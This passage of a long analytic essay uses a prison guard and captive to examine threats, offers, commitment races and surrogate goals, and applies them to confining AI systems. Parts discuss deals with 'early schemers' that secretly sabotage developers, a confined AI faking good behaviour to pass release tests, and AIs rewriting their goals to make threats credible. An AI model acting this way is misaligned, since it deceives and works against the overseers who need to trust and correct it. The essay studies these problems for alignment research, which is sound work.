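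Supporters reply that the guard doesn't need dice, because a limited probability of release works as long as the captive can't predict her decision. Governments with nuclear weapons often leave their enemies unsure what would provoke them, and people don't generally call this gambling. A prison could send each case to one of several officials who weigh threats differently. Each official would give reasons, and the captive would still face a chance of release that he couldn't improve. The exception in the Los Angeles County rules, which lets the Sheriff approve a release, may already work this way. Keren and Teigen found that people dislike using an actual coin more than the general idea of leaving a choice to chance, so the public might well accept this arrangement more easily than a random draw.

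But officials who give reasons are no longer drawing at random. If they tend to give in when there are more hostages, or when the hostage is a senior officer, captives will notice and choose their hostages accordingly. The overall rate of release could stay at 30% while a prisoner who seized three officers had an 80% chance of release. He would expect to gain 7 from that threat if the punishment stayed the same. To prevent this, the prison would have to keep the chance of release below the limit for every kind of threat, including those officials would find hardest to refuse.

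## The case for release as a trade or as the captive's due

A guard can refuse every threat and still have reason to let some captives go. Suppose a prisoner who holds no hostage offers to show the warden where a gang has hidden weapons, in return for his freedom. If she values finding the weapons at 70 and releasing him at -40, she gains 30 by accepting. A warden who never releases anyone would forgo that gain, and she would also keep holding people who should not be in prison. But she needs a way to tell a trade from a threat, because a captive can word either one as the other.

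### What refusal is compared with

Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" classes a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave a person worse off than the normal or expected course of events would. The course handout on Nozick illustrates the difficulty with this test by describing a drowning man whose rescuer sets a condition for saving him. The rescuer is making a threat if people routinely save the drowning, but an offer if they routinely let them drown.

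"Expected" can also mean what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known case, which Kiener quotes, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the man or own him. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here makes it a threat. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier who normally charges an addict $20 a dose now demands an unpleasant task as well. The addict prefers the usual arrangement to what ought to happen, which is that he gets no drugs, so this too is a threat.

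The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that a shopkeeper who raises his prices also leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making a poorer offer. According to a second course handout, on Frankfurt, his alternative is to ask what would happen if the person making the proposal did not intervene at all.

These baselines can disagree about a captive who tells a sick warden, "Free me or I will not cure you."

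| Who the captive is | Compared with what she expected | Compared with what he ought to do | Compared with life without him |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prisoner who happens to know the cure | Offer | Threat, if he has a duty to save her | Offer |
| An inmate doctor who has treated her for a year | Threat | Threat, if he has a duty to continue | Offer |
| The man who poisoned her | Threat | Threat | Threat |

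The last row depends on starting the comparison before the poisoning. If it started afterwards, even the poisoner would seem to make an offer, since the victim would be dying anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Zimmerman, in which an employer offers a destitute islander a job at starvation wages while stopping anyone on the island from building a boat. Zimmerman compared the job with what the islander could have had if the employer had not interfered, and concluded that the offer was coercive.

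Kiener reports that Feinberg would go further, holding that an offer can coerce someone who has no acceptable alternative, even if the person making it did nothing to cause her trouble. On that view, the prisoner who happens to know the cure may be coercing the warden. But even if he is, it doesn't follow that she should refuse. Releasing a prisoner who poisoned her gives other prisoners a reason to poison her, whereas releasing one who happens to know the cure gives them a reason to learn medicine.

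### The captive who should be free

Nozick's rule works badly when the guard is the one doing wrong. Suppose an innocent prisoner tells the warden he will give the newspapers proof of his innocence unless she frees him. She expected the story to stay hidden and would prefer that, so by Nozick's rule he is threatening her. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer's test gives a better answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he counted a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means that it would violate her rights. The warden has no right to keep a wrongful imprisonment secret, so the prisoner is not threatening her.

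If the same man seized an officer and threatened to stab him, this would count as a threat under Wertheimer's test, because the officer has done nothing to lose his right not to be stabbed. The prisoner's innocence would still be a reason to release him, as it was before the threat.

In practice the warden may not know whether the prisoner is innocent. Let w be the chance that he is, and suppose that freeing an innocent man does 60 worth of good, while freeing a guilty one does 40 worth of harm. Leaving the threat aside, she should release him if 60w is greater than 40(1 - w), that is, if w is above 40%. Guilty and innocent prisoners both want to get out, so she learns little about w from a demand for release. If innocent men are less likely to take hostages, a violent demand is slight evidence of guilt.

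This suggests that a prison should judge claims of innocence separately from threats. It can review those claims on a fixed timetable, with the same standard of proof for everyone, without speeding up a review because a prisoner has made a threat or delaying one to avoid looking weak. Otherwise a wrongly held man might learn that taking a hostage is the quickest way to get a hearing. This works only if the reviews are honest and reasonably quick. If they never free anyone, an innocent man has no peaceful way out, and his jailers have little basis for saying he should have waited for one.

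Zimmerman would object to making so much depend on rights. He argued that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, and that an account based on prior wrongs misses this. In an example he took from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, a donor threatens to stop giving money to a college unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and may be asking for something just, but Zimmerman still counts the threat as coercive. This is a serious objection to Wertheimer's account of coercion, but it matters less to the warden, because she can admit that an innocent man is putting pressure on her and still owe him his freedom.

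### Whether carrying it out would cost the captive

The warden can also ask whether the captive would lose by doing what he says he will do, and whether he would still do it if he knew she could never give in. By both tests, the prisoner in the workshop is making a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly suggests comparing what a person says he will do with a "default option", which might be what he would have done if he were simply pursuing his own interests.

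This test usually gives sensible answers about eviction. A landlord who tells a tenant to pay the rent or leave can let the flat to someone else, so he would evict her even if he knew she would never pay. A tenant who ignored him because she had learned to ignore threats would lose her home. But suppose nobody else wants the flat, and going to court costs more than the landlord could recover. He would then lose money by evicting her, and would do it only to keep his other tenants paying. By this test, his demand is a threat. Most people would still think he was entitled to evict her, and she has no right to live there for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about firing workers who shirk and cutting off electricity to customers who don't pay, both of which are normal and generally accepted.

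*Factors of extortion scenarios* adds the case of a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. If a selfish person would not normally help, the law technically extorts help from him. But most people benefit from living under such a law, whereas most would be better off if nobody practised extortion. This difference may explain why people accept some costly threats and condemn others. It also means a guard who refuses to give in to any costly threat would sometimes be resisting a useful rule.

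A captive can also try to pass the test by working himself up until he would enjoy the stabbing, or his gang can give the knife to its most vengeful member. Either way, the stabbing no longer leaves the person who does it worse off. The guard should then look at why that person came to want it. If the gang chose him because his hatred would make her open the gate, opening it would encourage other gangs to do the same.

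The test is most useful in the case of the cure. Suppose the cure is worth 90 to the warden, and trading the prisoner's release for it gains her 50. If he would have cured her anyway, out of kindness or to pass the time, he is holding back only to win his freedom, and a warden known never to trade would get the cure without releasing him. If he would not have cured her anyway, that warden gets no cure. Let k be the chance that he would cure her without being released in return. Refusing to trade gains her 90k on average, so she should refuse only if k is above about 56%, and she can lose by refusing too readily as well as by trading too readily.

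### Why a good trade can fail

Even when both sides would gain, a trade can fail because one of them has to go first. Suppose the prisoner will reveal the hidden weapons only after he is free. Freedom is worth 10 to him if he keeps quiet, but only 8 if he keeps his promise, because the gang may come after him. The warden can foresee that he will keep quiet, so she refuses to release him. She misses a gain of 30, and he misses a gain of 8.

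Thomas Hobbes described the general problem in 1651 when he wrote that whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after" (quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion). He thought going first was reasonable only if some power stood ready to punish the other side for breaking the agreement.

Schelling describes a kidnapper who regrets the kidnapping and wants to let his victim go, but fears that the victim will inform on him. The victim would gladly promise silence, but both of them know that he will have every reason to talk once he is free. Schelling suggests that if the victim has ever done something shameful enough to expose him to blackmail, he could confess it to the kidnapper. If he hasn't, he could commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. Either way, the victim would be safer because the kidnapper would have something to reveal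 if the victim talked.

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a driver finds a stranger dying in the desert and offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can't enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Death would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a causal reasoner has nothing to gain by paying. If she knows this about herself, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her behind. An evidential reasoner fails in the same way. A functional reasoner pays, because if she decided not to, the driver would almost certainly have left her in the desert.

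If the driver is equally likely to misjudge hitchhikers who would pay and those who wouldn't, a hitchhiker who would pay loses $10,990 on average, mostly because of the 1% chance that the driver disbelieves her. One who wouldn't pay loses $990,000 on average. The theory under which the warden should refuse a prisoner's threat therefore also implies that a prisoner should keep his word after she frees him, provided that she could foresee whether he would. Gauthier's later view also supports keeping such promises, because the hitchhiker who pays is still far better off than if she had been unable to promise.

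Guards are rarely as good at spotting lies as Parfit's driver. The warden should accept the trade for the weapons only if the chance that the prisoner will keep his word is above 40/70, or about 57%. Suppose she can tell honest promises from false ones 90% of the time. If half of the prisoners who promise mean it, a promise she believes has a 90% chance of being honest, and she should trade. If only one in ten means it, that chance falls to 50%, and she should refuse.

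### Making promises binding

The simplest remedy is for the prisoner to reveal the weapons first and for the warden to free him once her staff find them. The warden then has a reason to break the agreement, since she has what she wanted and would save 40 by keeping him locked up. But a prison is easier to hold to an agreement than an escaped prisoner, and in general the side that is easier to hold should act last. A prison has an address, a reputation and a budget, and a court can order it to keep its word. Schelling observes that companies value the "right" to be sued because nobody would otherwise lend to them or sign contracts with them.

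When the captive performs last, he can offer a surety, something he will lose if he breaks his word. He saves only 2 by keeping quiet about the weapons, so a bond worth slightly more than that would be enough, even though the warden is risking 40. His family might put up the money, or a friend might agree to stay behind in his place, much as rulers once exchanged hostages to guarantee treaties. Someone neutral should hold the bond, because a guard who could keep it might claim that the captive had broken his promise.

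The two sides can also divide the trade into steps. Schelling imagines two people who will each give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to go first with the whole sum, but if they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one payment. The warden might do the same if the weapons are in ten places and she can release the prisoner gradually, starting with supervised days outside. If she loses 4 at each step and each hiding place is worth 7 to her, she loses only 4 if the prisoner breaks the promise at the first step.

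The prisoner also has a reason to continue. Each step gives him 1 in freedom, less 0.2 for the danger, so if he cheated at the first step he would avoid the 0.2 but lose 7.2 from the remaining nine. At the last step he has nothing further to lose, and if both sides reason backwards from there, as in the chain-store paradox, the whole arrangement can collapse. A bond worth slightly more than 0.2 would prevent this, and he would need one ten times as large to guarantee the trade all at once. Some releases can't be divided into steps, because a captive who could disappear for good on his first day outside has in effect been fully released that day.

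The agreement should also depend on something both sides can check. Schelling notes that a vote buyer can't see how anyone voted in a secret ballot, so he may have to pay according to who wins. The warden can't tell whether a prisoner has told her everything he knows, but she can count the weapons her staff find.

Courts can enforce such agreements, but it matters which ones they enforce. Hobbes held that promises made out of fear are binding unless the law forbids them. If courts followed him, the man in the workshop could force the warden at knifepoint to sign a promise of release and rely on a judge to uphold it. Schelling points out that being unable to make binding promises can protect people from extortion. The secret ballot, for example, helps protect a voter from threats because he can't prove how he voted, though this also makes it harder for him to sell his vote. A prison would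 do best if courts enforced the promises it made in fair trades but not those it made under threat.

Finally, the guard can set a test in advance and release anyone who passes. This suits a captive she is holding only until she can be sure he is safe. His demands become irrelevant because he can get out only by meeting a standard she chose before he made them. People who discuss confining AI systems raise the same possibility. If a system's makers mean its confinement to be temporary, a gatekeeper who would never release it, whatever the evidence, is not doing the job. But a captive may learn to fake his way through any such test. A prisoner can behave well for years because he knows someone is watching, and a clever AI system might do the same.

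### Promises between people and AI systems

In June 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposed agreements with AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take control. The developers would pay such a system, rather than release it, to reveal what it had been doing, stop sabotaging their work and point out security flaws. Because an AI system can't sue anyone, the payment would go to a foundation whose trustees had a duty to serve the system's interests. A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the system had kept its side of the agreement.

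A captive AI has unusually good reasons to distrust an offered deal. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AI systems are very poorly placed to know what is true. Developers control what a system sees and remembers, and could invent an agreement as a test. By default, the system would also forget the negotiation, while the developers would remember everything it had admitted. Redwood Research suggests that developers promise compensation for such admissions and build a track record by making small deals and paying out at once. A larger payment can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly large one may increase it.

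The AI system also has trouble making believable promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later reply, argues that earlier work underrated this problem and recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon. A system can show evidence of its own misbehaviour straight away, but a promise never to seize power may be impossible to check until much later. Redwood Research is more hopeful about delayed checks, because a system with money in escrow would have a stake in people staying in control. The escrow would work much like a prisoner's bond, as long as the system expected to lose more than it could gain by breaking its word.

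The reply also raises the question of what a holder may fairly trade. Some systems might want things that are very easy to provide, and it may be wrong for developers to provide them only in return for help. If developers gave such things freely, they would have less left to trade. Similarly, the warden can't fairly offer an innocent prisoner his freedom in return for information about the gang, because she already owes him his freedom.

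One reader objected that technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for humanity. The author agreed, and would be happy for governments to take over the negotiations if those governments took the risk seriously.

### Whether trade teaches captives to make demands

Some people oppose any bargaining with dangerous AI systems because it might invite blackmail. The same worry applies to prisons, where other inmates will hear that a man talked his way out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that paying an extortionist gives others a reason to threaten harm, while a successful trade gives them a reason to offer something useful. If the warden frees the man who found the weapons, other prisoners will start looking for weapons.

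Prisoners may also start hiding caches themselves. A prisoner who plants a cache and then "discovers" it only returns the warden to where she was, and releasing him leaves her 40 worse off. If a share f of the caches are planted, she gains 30(1 - f) - 40f on average, so the trade stops being worthwhile once f reaches about 43%. Governments face the same risk in prisoner exchanges, since an armed group may seize people just to have someone to exchange. The warden can reduce the risk by rewarding only information about things the prisoner could not have arranged himself, and by punishing anyone who arranges something in order to report it. She can also offer something smaller than release, such as a shorter sentence, so that prisoners have less to gain by cheating.

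Captives may also combine a threat with an offer. The man in the workshop could promise to reveal the weapons if the warden opens the gate and threaten to stab the officer if she doesn't. Philosophers call such a proposal a "throffer", and the Stanford Encyclopedia counts it as a threat because refusing leaves the other person worse off than normal. If the warden accepted, other prisoners would learn that they could take a hostage as long as they also had something to offer.

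Schelling's work suggests keeping the two negotiations separate. He shows that someone with no useful threat in either of two negotiations may gain one by linking them, and that the other side can protect itself by giving each negotiation to a different agent who is responsible only for that one. A prison could do this by refusing to discuss any trade until the hostage is free, then having a separate office consider offers. The prisoner would keep anything he could fairly trade, since he would still know where the weapons were. But the office would have to judge his information as if the siege had never happened, or prisoners would learn to take hostages to get its attention.

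## Whether the guard or the captive commits first

The main arguments for refusing a threat assume that the captive adapts to the guard. He learns about her rule, or works out how she reasons, and makes no threat because he expects it to fail. But he could decide to threaten her no matter how she would respond, and expect her to adapt to him.

### The captive's version of the argument

The warden can reason that if she refuses every prisoner, a prisoner who understands this will leave her alone. The prisoner can use the same reasoning to justify threatening every warden, however stubborn, since a warden who understands this will open the gate. Each plan works if the other side adapts. If neither side adapts, the prisoner stabs the officer, and the warden gets -100 and the prisoner -5, the worst result for both.

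The guard might hope to avoid this by refusing ordinary captives and giving in only to those who can't be deterred. The table gives the guard's result first and the captive's second.

| | Captive threatens only if he expects release | Captive threatens whatever he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Guard gives in only to undeterrable captives | No threat: 0, 0 | Release: -40, +10 |
| Guard refuses everyone | No threat: 0, 0 | Harm: -100, -5 |

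A captive facing the more flexible guard gains 10 by making himself undeterrable. The guard can remove that incentive only by refusing every captive and making sure each one knows this before he decides whether to become undeterrable. If a captive learns it too late, the officer dies.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, raises this objection about AI systems that bargain with each other. Someone who plans to reject unfair demands no matter what chooses that plan without looking at the other side's plan, to avoid being exploited. DiGiovanni asks why they should be confident the other side won't do the same.

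The warden and the prisoner can each have good reason to commit without knowing whether the other already has. If the warden doesn't commit, the prisoner will commit to his threat and she will lose 40. If she commits, she loses nothing if he hears about it in time, but 100 if he has already committed. So she should commit if she thinks the chance of his committing before he hears is below 40%. The prisoner gains 10 by committing if she hears in time and loses 5 if she has already committed, so he should commit if he thinks the chance that she already has is below two thirds.

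Suppose the guard thinks there is a 30% chance that the captive will bind himself, and the captive thinks there is a 50% chance that the guard will bind herself. The guard expects to lose 30 by binding herself, rather than 40 if she doesn't. The captive expects to gain 2.5 by binding himself, rather than nothing. Both therefore bind themselves, and the officer dies even though neither miscalculated.

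### Commitment races

If each side knows the value of committing first, they may race to do it. *The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other.

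Who commits first depends on how much each side has learned about the other when it commits, not on the date. A rule the warden adopts on Monday won't deter a prisoner who swears his oath on Tuesday without having heard of it. But if he had guessed on Sunday that she would adopt the rule, he would already have had a reason not to swear the oath. Even thinking carefully about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage, which gives both of them a reason to commit before they have thought much.

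Kokotajlo worries that such early commitments will be bad. In one of his examples, two AI systems each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet many years later, this small difference locks them into all-out war.

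One objection is that any sensible agent would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that agents do have a reason to learn more before committing, but that the advantage of committing early pushes them to act sooner than they otherwise would. Another objection is that people seldom fight damaging battles over threats. He replies that an AI system could bind itself just by changing its code, and that others might be less able to retaliate against it. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

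It is probably smaller in prisons, because people find it hard to bind themselves on a whim. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't commit herself to it. A prisoner who swears an oath in front of his cell block has a stronger commitment, but he can still back down and face the other inmates.

### Looking before committing

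The simplest way to avoid a clash would be for one side to find out what the other has done before committing itself, but *Taboo "equilibrium"* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why this can leave that side worse off. Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, bargain through programs, and Bob can inspect Alice's program before he chooses his own. Alice may guess that if Bob looks, he is probably willing to adapt to what he sees, so she can write her program to demand more if he has looked. If Bob foresees this, he may prefer to commit without looking and risk a fight. Similarly, a warden who makes a point of asking whether a prisoner has sworn an oath reveals that his answer might change her mind.

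Bob could instead choose a program that lowers its demands whenever they would clash with Alice's. But then Alice has a reason to demand more from such programs, just as captives have a reason to become undeterrable if the guard gives in to undeterrable captives.

A third possibility is that Alice and Bob reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's, like the identical reasoners in functional decision theory's standard example. DiGiovanni doubts that sharing a decision theory is enough for this. Alice and Bob might still have different evidence, or different ways of simplifying a problem too hard to solve exactly. A warden and a prisoner are even less alike, since they also want opposite things. Being smart therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will avoid catastrophic conflict, though DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid it in most cases.

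*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), also by DiGiovanni, suggests that an agent might even benefit from closing the channel through which it would learn about the other side's commitments. The warden could cut the phone line to the workshop and let the prisoner know. He would then think it more likely that she will bind herself before she hears of any oath, and if he puts that chance above two thirds, he has no reason to swear one. This is risky because he might also stop listening for her commitments.

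### Whether a good policy can ignore the order

A functional reasoner may reply that she doesn't need to race to commit first and can take her time to think. Whatever the captive has done by the time she decides, she can still act as she would have committed herself to act at the start. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, as Soares and Fallenstein recommended in the blackmail cases. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) responds to people who expect superintelligent AI systems to escape such problems by being updateless.

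DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent some foolish commitments. If two sides clash only because one overlooked a fair settlement, an updateless agent can correct the mistake later. But if both sides are updateless, each ignores anything that would weaken its position, including the other's demands. They are then back in the game of chicken, with each driver choosing blindly. Each will drive straight if it expected from the start that the other would probably swerve, and nothing guarantees that their starting expectations match.

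Soto describes a more general conflict between learning and keeping one's bargaining position. Suppose the warden starts by thinking that 10% of captives are undeterrable, so refusing everyone is the best policy. She then learns that the figure in her prison is 60%, above the break-even share of 40%. If she keeps refusing, she does worse than she would by always giving in, but if she starts giving in, captives have a reason to make themselves undeterrable, or at least to look it.

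The guard would like to learn everything and then use only the facts that are safe to use, but deciding which ones to use lets all of them influence her, and captives can take advantage of that. She might do fairly well by acting on facts that captives can't easily influence, such as how common a mental illness is, and ignoring displays of determination. Soto thinks such rules could work in practice, but doubts that any simple rule covers every case. Much also depends on when she fixed her starting beliefs. If she had thought about captives for only a few seconds before settling on a policy for life, she would probably have missed something important.

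### Captives who behave like falling boulders

If a boulder rolls towards your car, you should swerve, because refusing to give way has no effect on how many boulders fall. A captive might try to exploit the same reasoning by working himself into such a frenzy that he can no longer respond to anything the guard says or does, in the hope that she will give way to him as she would to a boulder. But if captives do this because guards give way, then giving way encourages more captives to do it.

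The captive's current behavior is therefore a poor guide. The guard needs to know whether the captive would have reached this state if guards never gave in. Suppose ten prisoners would reach it in a prison that gives in. Two are psychotic and would reach it anyway, while the other eight work themselves up to win their freedom. If the prison is known to refuse, the eight stay calm and only the two psychotic prisoners act.

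All ten prisoners would use the knife, and they may look much the same through a workshop window. The mental health expert on a federal negotiating team might be able to tell them apart, and then the warden could give in to the psychotic ones and refuse the others. If nobody can tell them apart, she needs one policy for all of them. Two psychotic prisoners in ten is 20%, below the same break-even share of 40%, so she should refuse everyone.

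The hardest case is a captive who made himself unresponsive because he expected guards in general to give in, without thinking about this guard. Some defenders of functional reasoning would still refuse him, because he did it to influence somebody. But if her reasoning had no effect on what he expected, he is like the prisoner who judged her by the last three wardens. Leaving later captives aside, refusing him makes sense only if enough other guards reason as she does. A captive who can't tell guards apart will stay calm if he thinks more than two thirds of them would refuse, so guards who reason alike can deter him together even if no single guard could.

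A captive can also make a demand through someone else. Suppose the prisoner's gang sends a junior member to the warden with a demand and a deadline that he has no power to change. Arguing with him is pointless, but the people who sent him chose to do so and will benefit if the warden gives in. She should ask whether they would have sent him if they had known she would refuse. If not, she should treat his message as a threat.

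Prisons use envoys too, since federal negotiators have no authority to make decisions. If both sides sent envoys who couldn't bargain, the two could talk without settling anything.

### What could favour one side

Guards have an advantage if they can cooperate. For the warden, a refusal that prevents only one later release isn't worth the loss. But if it would also prevent one release at each of two other prisons, the three prisons together would save 120 for an extra loss of 60, so they would benefit from agreeing in advance that all of them will refuse. They might also share the loss, which otherwise falls entirely on the prison where the officer dies.

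A prison can also usually commit first. On the day an inmate arrives, it can tell him its rule against release, long before he has an officer to threaten. Any oath he swears later is a response to that rule, and he can't easily claim he hadn't heard of it. The prison gets what it wants if nobody acts, whereas the captive has to take a hostage and make his threat believable.

The captive's main advantage is that he has far less to lose from a clash than the guard does, as in the contest between a guard and a group that keeps coming back. Captives can also cooperate. A gang that punishes members for backing down makes every member's threats more believable. The warden, however, answers to a public that may demand an exception once it has seen the hostage's face.

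AI systems might be able to strengthen either position by changing their own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how a system might give itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, so that others would believe its threats. It might also give itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail. Either change helps only if others can see that the system has made it. The paper adds that the ability to change goals could make reputation a weaker restraint, because a system that had broken a promise could regain trust by changing its goals again.

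These advantages don't all favor the same side. The prison's early start probably matters most with captives it has held for years. A guard can't count on it with a new captive who has heard nothing about her, so it makes sense for her to prepare for a clash in which neither side gives in.

### Surrogate goals

A guard can prepare by giving the captive something harmless to threaten. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann imagines that Alice values her life more than her money, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes herself so that she also cares very strongly that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, the sphere gets made but she stays alive.

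The sphere is a surrogate goal, an added goal that gives threateners something harmless to threaten in place of what one cares about. Baumann chose such a specific object so that the goal would rarely affect Alice's behaviour when nobody was threatening her. People can't usually decide to care about platinum spheres, although he suggests that strong reactions to flag burning might work similarly. Such a goal should be easier to build into an AI system.

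Suppose the warden could come to treat the burning of a certain flag as being as bad as an officer's death. A prisoner who would have threatened an officer could then threaten the flag instead, with the same chance of release. This works only under fairly strict conditions.

The prisoner has to believe that the guard cares about the flag. Once he has switched to threatening it, she has a strong reason to refuse him, because she would lose only a piece of cloth. If she would release him 60% of the time to save an officer but only 30% of the time to save the flag, he expects to gain 4 by threatening the officer and to lose 0.5 by threatening the flag, so he will seize the officer. If she treats both threats the same, he has no reason to prefer either. She could give him a reason to prefer the flag by releasing him slightly less often for an officer, say 58% of the time, which would lower his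 expected gain from that threat to 3.7.

The captive must also lose as much by burning the flag as he would by stabbing the officer. If the prison punished flag-burning lightly, so that he lost 1 instead of 5, he would expect to gain 2.3 from a threat with a 30% chance of securing his release. The surrogate goal would then expose Alice to threats that she would otherwise have deterred. Baumann argues that adopting the goal should ideally leave threats exactly as attractive as before. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish Alice for adopting it, and they would aim that punishment at what she really cares about.

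Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study a broader class of such changes, in which people give new instructions to the representatives who act for them, and none of the people ends up worse off than under the old instructions. The people don't need to predict how the representatives will play or agree on what would be fair. In the prison, the captive does as well by threatening the flag as he would have by threatening the officer, and the guard does better whenever the captive carries out his threat.

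Even so, one side may refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists three obstacles: people may demand more once a failed negotiation does less harm, they may stay out to look aggressive, and they may disagree about which possible improvement to adopt. The first could easily arise in the prison. If officials knew they would lose only a flag in a failed siege, they might adopt a tougher policy, and a prisoner who expected this would keep threatening officers.

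In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study programs that can read each other's code and look for arrangements that each side would choose for itself. According to a summary of their work, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, both sides can plausibly have reason to adopt strategies that leave neither worse off than the peaceful agreement it likes least would. The warden's least preferred peaceful agreement is a release, so a similar guarantee would limit her loss to 40.

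### An experiment with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, April 2026) reports what it describes as the first experiments on surrogate goals. The researchers wanted language models to treat a threat to burn money exactly as they would an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours about his business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

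They compared four methods:

1. A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
3. A three-step method asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
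4. A variant of the three-step method uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step method, the model that decides whether to give in is never told that the threat was harmless, so that fact doesn't lead it to refuse. The warden would need something similar, such as a messenger who, whenever a prisoner threatened the flag, told her that an officer was in danger.

The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, all from 2023 and 2024. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote instructions that made the models' responses more varied and discouraged them from giving in to pointless threats. They then asked each model about each scenario 20 times and recorded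 how often it gave in. Those rates partly reflect the instructions, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would give in without them.

Fine-tuning, tested only on GPT-3.5, came closest to making the two responses match. The three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The error is the squared difference between the two chances of giving in, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

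Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether the models would start protecting money when nobody was making a threat, using 1,216 other scenarios in which money might burn. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. When models reasoned in writing before answering, the simple prompt changed their behaviour by slightly more than 5 points and fine-tuning by about 9. Without that reasoning, the simple prompt changed it by more than 10 points, which the researchers thought would usually be unacceptable.

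The simple prompt also greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores didn't fall, but it refused far more often to say whether it agreed with various statements. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on general ability. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects overall.

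These results show that a model can respond to a surrogate threat much as it would to a real one. But the scenarios fixed the threat in advance, so no one had to persuade the threatener to target the money instead of the business. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real target might run advertisements to counter the rumours, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

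### What a surrogate goal leaves unchanged

A surrogate goal protects the hostage, but if it works as intended, the guard releases the captive exactly as often as before. The table shows the guard's average loss from each threat, depending on how often she gives in.

| Chance of release | Loss if the captive threatens an officer | Loss if he threatens the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 82 | 12 |
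| 60% | 64 | 24 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 |

Baumann's proposal helps a guard most if she always refuses, because every captive who can't be deterred now burns a flag instead of killing someone. It doesn't help a guard who always gives in, since no captive ever had to carry out a threat against her. Baumann says the proposal doesn't stop extortionists from gaining resources, and he recommends combining it with other defences.

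If nobody could recapture the captive, release may be what the guard fears most. If release would do 90 units of harm and she gives in to 30% of threats, a surrogate goal lowers her average loss per threat from 97 to 27. But she still releases the captive just as often, and those releases account for all of the remaining 27.

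## Whether the guard could be a copy made by the captive

In every case so far, the guard knew that she was the guard. If the captive could copy people, she might no longer be certain of this, and would have to ask whether she was a copy held hostage. This is a question of self-locating belief, meaning belief about who, where or when one is rather than about what the world is like. Philosophers were debating it before anyone applied it to a confined AI, and their best-known case puts a villain in the guard's position.

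### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The case comes from Adam Elga's 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battle station on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the station. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

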